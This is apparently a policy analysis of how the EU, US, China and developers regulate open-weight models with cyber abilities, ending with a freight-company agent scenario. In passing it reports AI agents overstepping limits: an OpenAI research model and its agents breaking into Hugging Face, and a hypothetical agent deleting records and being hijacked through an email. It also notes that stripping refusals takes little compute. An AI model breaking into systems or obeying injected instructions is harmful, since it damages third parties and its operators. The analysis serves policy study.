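Computing power alone is a poor guide to which open models are dangerous. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters per token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and the first pass of training for the GLM-5 family covered 27 trillion tokens. That makes 6.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, about two-thirds of the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would have crossed the threshold after 16 trillion tokens, far fewer than GLM-5's 27 trillion. The presumption therefore probably covers Kimi K3 but may miss GLM-5.3, which is better at building exploits. However, post-training may have taken GLM-5.3 over the threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model that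 falls below it.

Someone who modifies a model can legally become its provider. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* puts the usual threshold for a modification at one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. For GLM-5.3, that equals training on another 9 trillion tokens. A company that retrained it on a billion tokens of its own records would use about 0.004% of the original computing power. Removing a model's refusals also takes very little computing power, so a company could do it without taking on a provider's duties. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

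The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

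The European Commission's strongest power is much less effective against open-weight models. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The developer of a closed model could carry out such an order within hours. An order against an open-weight model could stop the developer and European hosts from offering it, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

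The Act may also leave a gap for models that have not yet been released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. OpenAI's internal research model was at that stage when it broke into Hugging Face. Huxiu concludes that it is unclear whether the safety duties applied, though the duty to notify the Commission during development suggests that the Act covers this stage to some extent.

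Deployers have few duties so far. Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, will apply to them from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 when the AI is part of a regulated product. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight EU countries had told the Commission whom to contact.

### California and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a safety report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects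 employees who report dangers.

California's SB 53 makes no exception for open-weight models, but its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations probably excludes the leading Chinese ones. GLM-5.3's initial training used about one-fifteenth of that amount, and Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Huxiu notes that the law counts retraining towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Illinois's AI safety law goes further by naming development as well as deployment.

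No federal law imposes similar duties. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it asks for:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
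- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's first item applies during training, so it covers the unreleased models that EU law may miss. But President Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and Duball found no means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to later laws (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

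Each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

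The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Z.ai (GLM-5.3), Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and Amazon (Ergo) did not sign, so the accord does not directly apply to the open-weight models that a builder is most likely to choose as a controller.

### The American debate over a ban

In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, US officials considered ways to discourage companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings as options. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had examined a harsher step: putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off Americans without a licence from the laboratories' technology.

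Twenty-five organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, quickly signed a letter opposing early restrictions on open-weight models, according to Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). Anthropic, Google and xAI did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a compulsory government review of both open and closed models before release.

On August 4 the US administration told companies about a voluntary testing scheme for closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. The scheme left out open-weight models, both American and Chinese. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might review open models later if their abilities increased sharply.

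The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because the government would test models that their developers can still withdraw but skip models that nobody can withdraw. A voluntary scheme would have had little influence on Chinese developers anyway. CAISI does test Chinese models, but usually after release, when it is too late to stop publication, though the results can still help defenders prepare.

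Mozilla wrote in September that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, and was relying on purchasing limits and competition from American models. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies adopt it (NIST). These measures affect government contractors and agencies, but leave other companies free to use Chinese weights.

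In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority. A good American model could draw builders away from Chinese models without a ban. Dangerous models would still be available, though, and an attacker will choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

### China

A Chinese law could directly bind the developers of most leading open-weight models, which neither the EU nor the US can easily do. China has no general AI law yet but plans one. Its 2023 interim rules on generative AI bind companies that offer services to the public in China. They exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so they do not cover an agent that a company runs only for its own staff. A future law would affect the risks in this area most if it required testing before developers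 published a model's weights.

### Developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic can enforce registration for their models most capable of building exploits because every request goes through them, so they can check who is asking and cut off a customer who lied. A company whose agent has an open-weight controller would still have to register before the controller could send work to one of these closed models.

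Z.ai could control access to GLM-5.3 in a similar way only during the two-week delay before it published the weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model afterwards. The company defended publication by arguing that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the opposite view in a post on August 17. He linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Critics can question his motives, because OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. But whether his warning is correct depends on what attackers can do with the weights.

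Mozilla defends open models mainly because their users own them. Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, writes that neither group asked permission and that neither could have rented what it needed. These small, specialised models fall far short of the abilities that worry Brockman. A rule limited to models with advanced cyber skills would not affect them, but a ban on all open-weight models, or on those from one country, could affect models like them.

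Licences give a developer some control after release. Moonshot's licence restricts hosts for commercial reasons, and a developer could forbid dangerous uses in the same way. But to enforce the ban, the developer would have to discover the breach and sue. The threat of a lawsuit may deter an established company but will not deter a criminal. The MIT licence, which Z.ai also used for the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash (320 billion parameters), does not restrict dangerous uses at all.

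Closed developers' defences against distillation can also affect honest builders. According to Zhou, Anthropic introduced one in October that restricts users from altering a conversation's history. Scaffolds alter the history whenever they condense a long task, so some builders may have to adapt theirs.

### Four policies and one company

Suppose a freight company downloads GLM-5.3, retrains it on its own records and runs it as an agent's controller on its own servers. The agent books shipments and writes to customers. The retraining accidentally weakens the model's refusals. The agent then deletes shipping records by mistake, an email hijacks it, and an employee uses it to attack another company. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each policy would help.

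| Policy | Deleted records | Hijacking | Attack by an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Little |
| Capability test before release | No | No | Yes, if it blocked the model |
| Duties on hosts and chip suppliers | No | No | Hardly |
| Duties on deployers | Yes | Yes | Somewhat |

**Duties on developers.** If Z.ai had to test its models for destructive mistakes and hijacking and publish the results, the freight company could pick a safer model or add the protections GLM-5.3 lacks. The tests would not cover the company's retraining, its scaffold or the permissions it gives the agent. The requirement would burden the freight company little unless Z.ai withheld its models rather than comply.

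If only closed developers have these duties, the duties are useful only until open models catch up. Suppose an auditor needs four months from a closed model's release to examine it. With a three-month lag, an open model of similar ability would come out a month before the audit was finished. With a ten-month lag, defenders would have six months to act on the findings before the open model came out. A shorter lag therefore makes it more important to bind open developers as well.

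**A capability test before release** is the only policy that could have kept GLM-5.3 out of the employee's hands, because nobody can recall the weights later. It would not prevent blunders or hijacking, which can happen with a model that passes. It would also miss abilities that people add after release. GLM-5.3 gained its exploit skills in post-training, so a test of GLM-5.2 would not have revealed them. To find such abilities, testers would have to retrain the model and improve its scaffold as an attacker might.

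Running the test need not cost much. The UK AI Security Institute estimates $46 a run, so ten attempts on its simulated company network cost $460 with GLM-5.2, though expert preparation would cost far more. The main drawback is for users, when a model fails the test. Without GLM-5.3, the freight company might have stayed with GLM-5.2, which scored little more than half as high as GLM-5.3 on a test of automating work. All legitimate users would face that loss, however harmless their work.

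Delaying a model's release for testing helps more when open models are only a short time behind closed ones. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate and need three months to patch each one. If the lag is three months, they patch none of the flaws before open models catch up, and a one-month delay raises the share patched to 25%. If the lag is ten months, they already patch 70%, and the same delay raises the share only to 73%. A government might therefore hold a model back longer when open models are close behind, and rely more on faster patching when they are further behind.

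**Duties on hosts and chip suppliers.** A host could check its customers' identities, watch for attacks and cut off offenders, but the freight company has no host. A chip supplier would know only that the company had bought a server. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte processors. A rule broad enough to cover that purchase would also cover a huge number of ordinary buyers, and it would not reach servers that companies already own.

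Suppliers could find out more by building monitoring into the chips, but this would reduce the privacy that leads many companies to run their own models. Renters would also lose some privacy if hosts had to read their task histories. For companies with their own servers, the lag between closed and open models doesn't affect what a host can see. For renters, checks by hosts are more valuable when the lag is three months rather than ten, because defenders have had less time to prepare for what the newest open models can do. With a ten-month lag, hosts could also learn from the misuse that closed providers had already caught.

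**Duties on deployers.** The freight company can see the whole task and controls the agent's permissions, so it is best placed to prevent the deletion and the hijacking. A law could require it to limit those permissions, keep logs, get a person's approval for irreversible actions and report serious incidents. Logs and limits on internet access would also make the employee's attack harder, but they would not help against an attack by the company's managers or by a criminal working alone.

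The staff time needed to approve an agent's actions depends heavily on how lawmakers word the requirement. Suppose the agent does 10,000 tasks a month, and 2% of them include one irreversible action that takes a minute to approve. Approving only those actions would take a little over three hours a month. If the law required approval for every tool call, at 50 calls per task and a minute per call, approvals would take more than 8,300 hours a month, the work of about 52 full-time staff.

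Courts may impose some duties before lawmakers do. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in argue that OpenAI cannot escape liability by saying its agents acted autonomously. OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, so a ruling could also matter to deployers.

Deployers need these precautions however long the lag is, because even a weak controller can delete records. A short lag mainly means deployers will get stronger open controllers sooner and probably give them longer tasks. If the lag stayed at three months, open models would match the best closed models of early December 2026 by March 2027. If it were ten months, they would match them by October 2027. Both dates are before the EU's high-risk rules start applying to deployers in December 2027.
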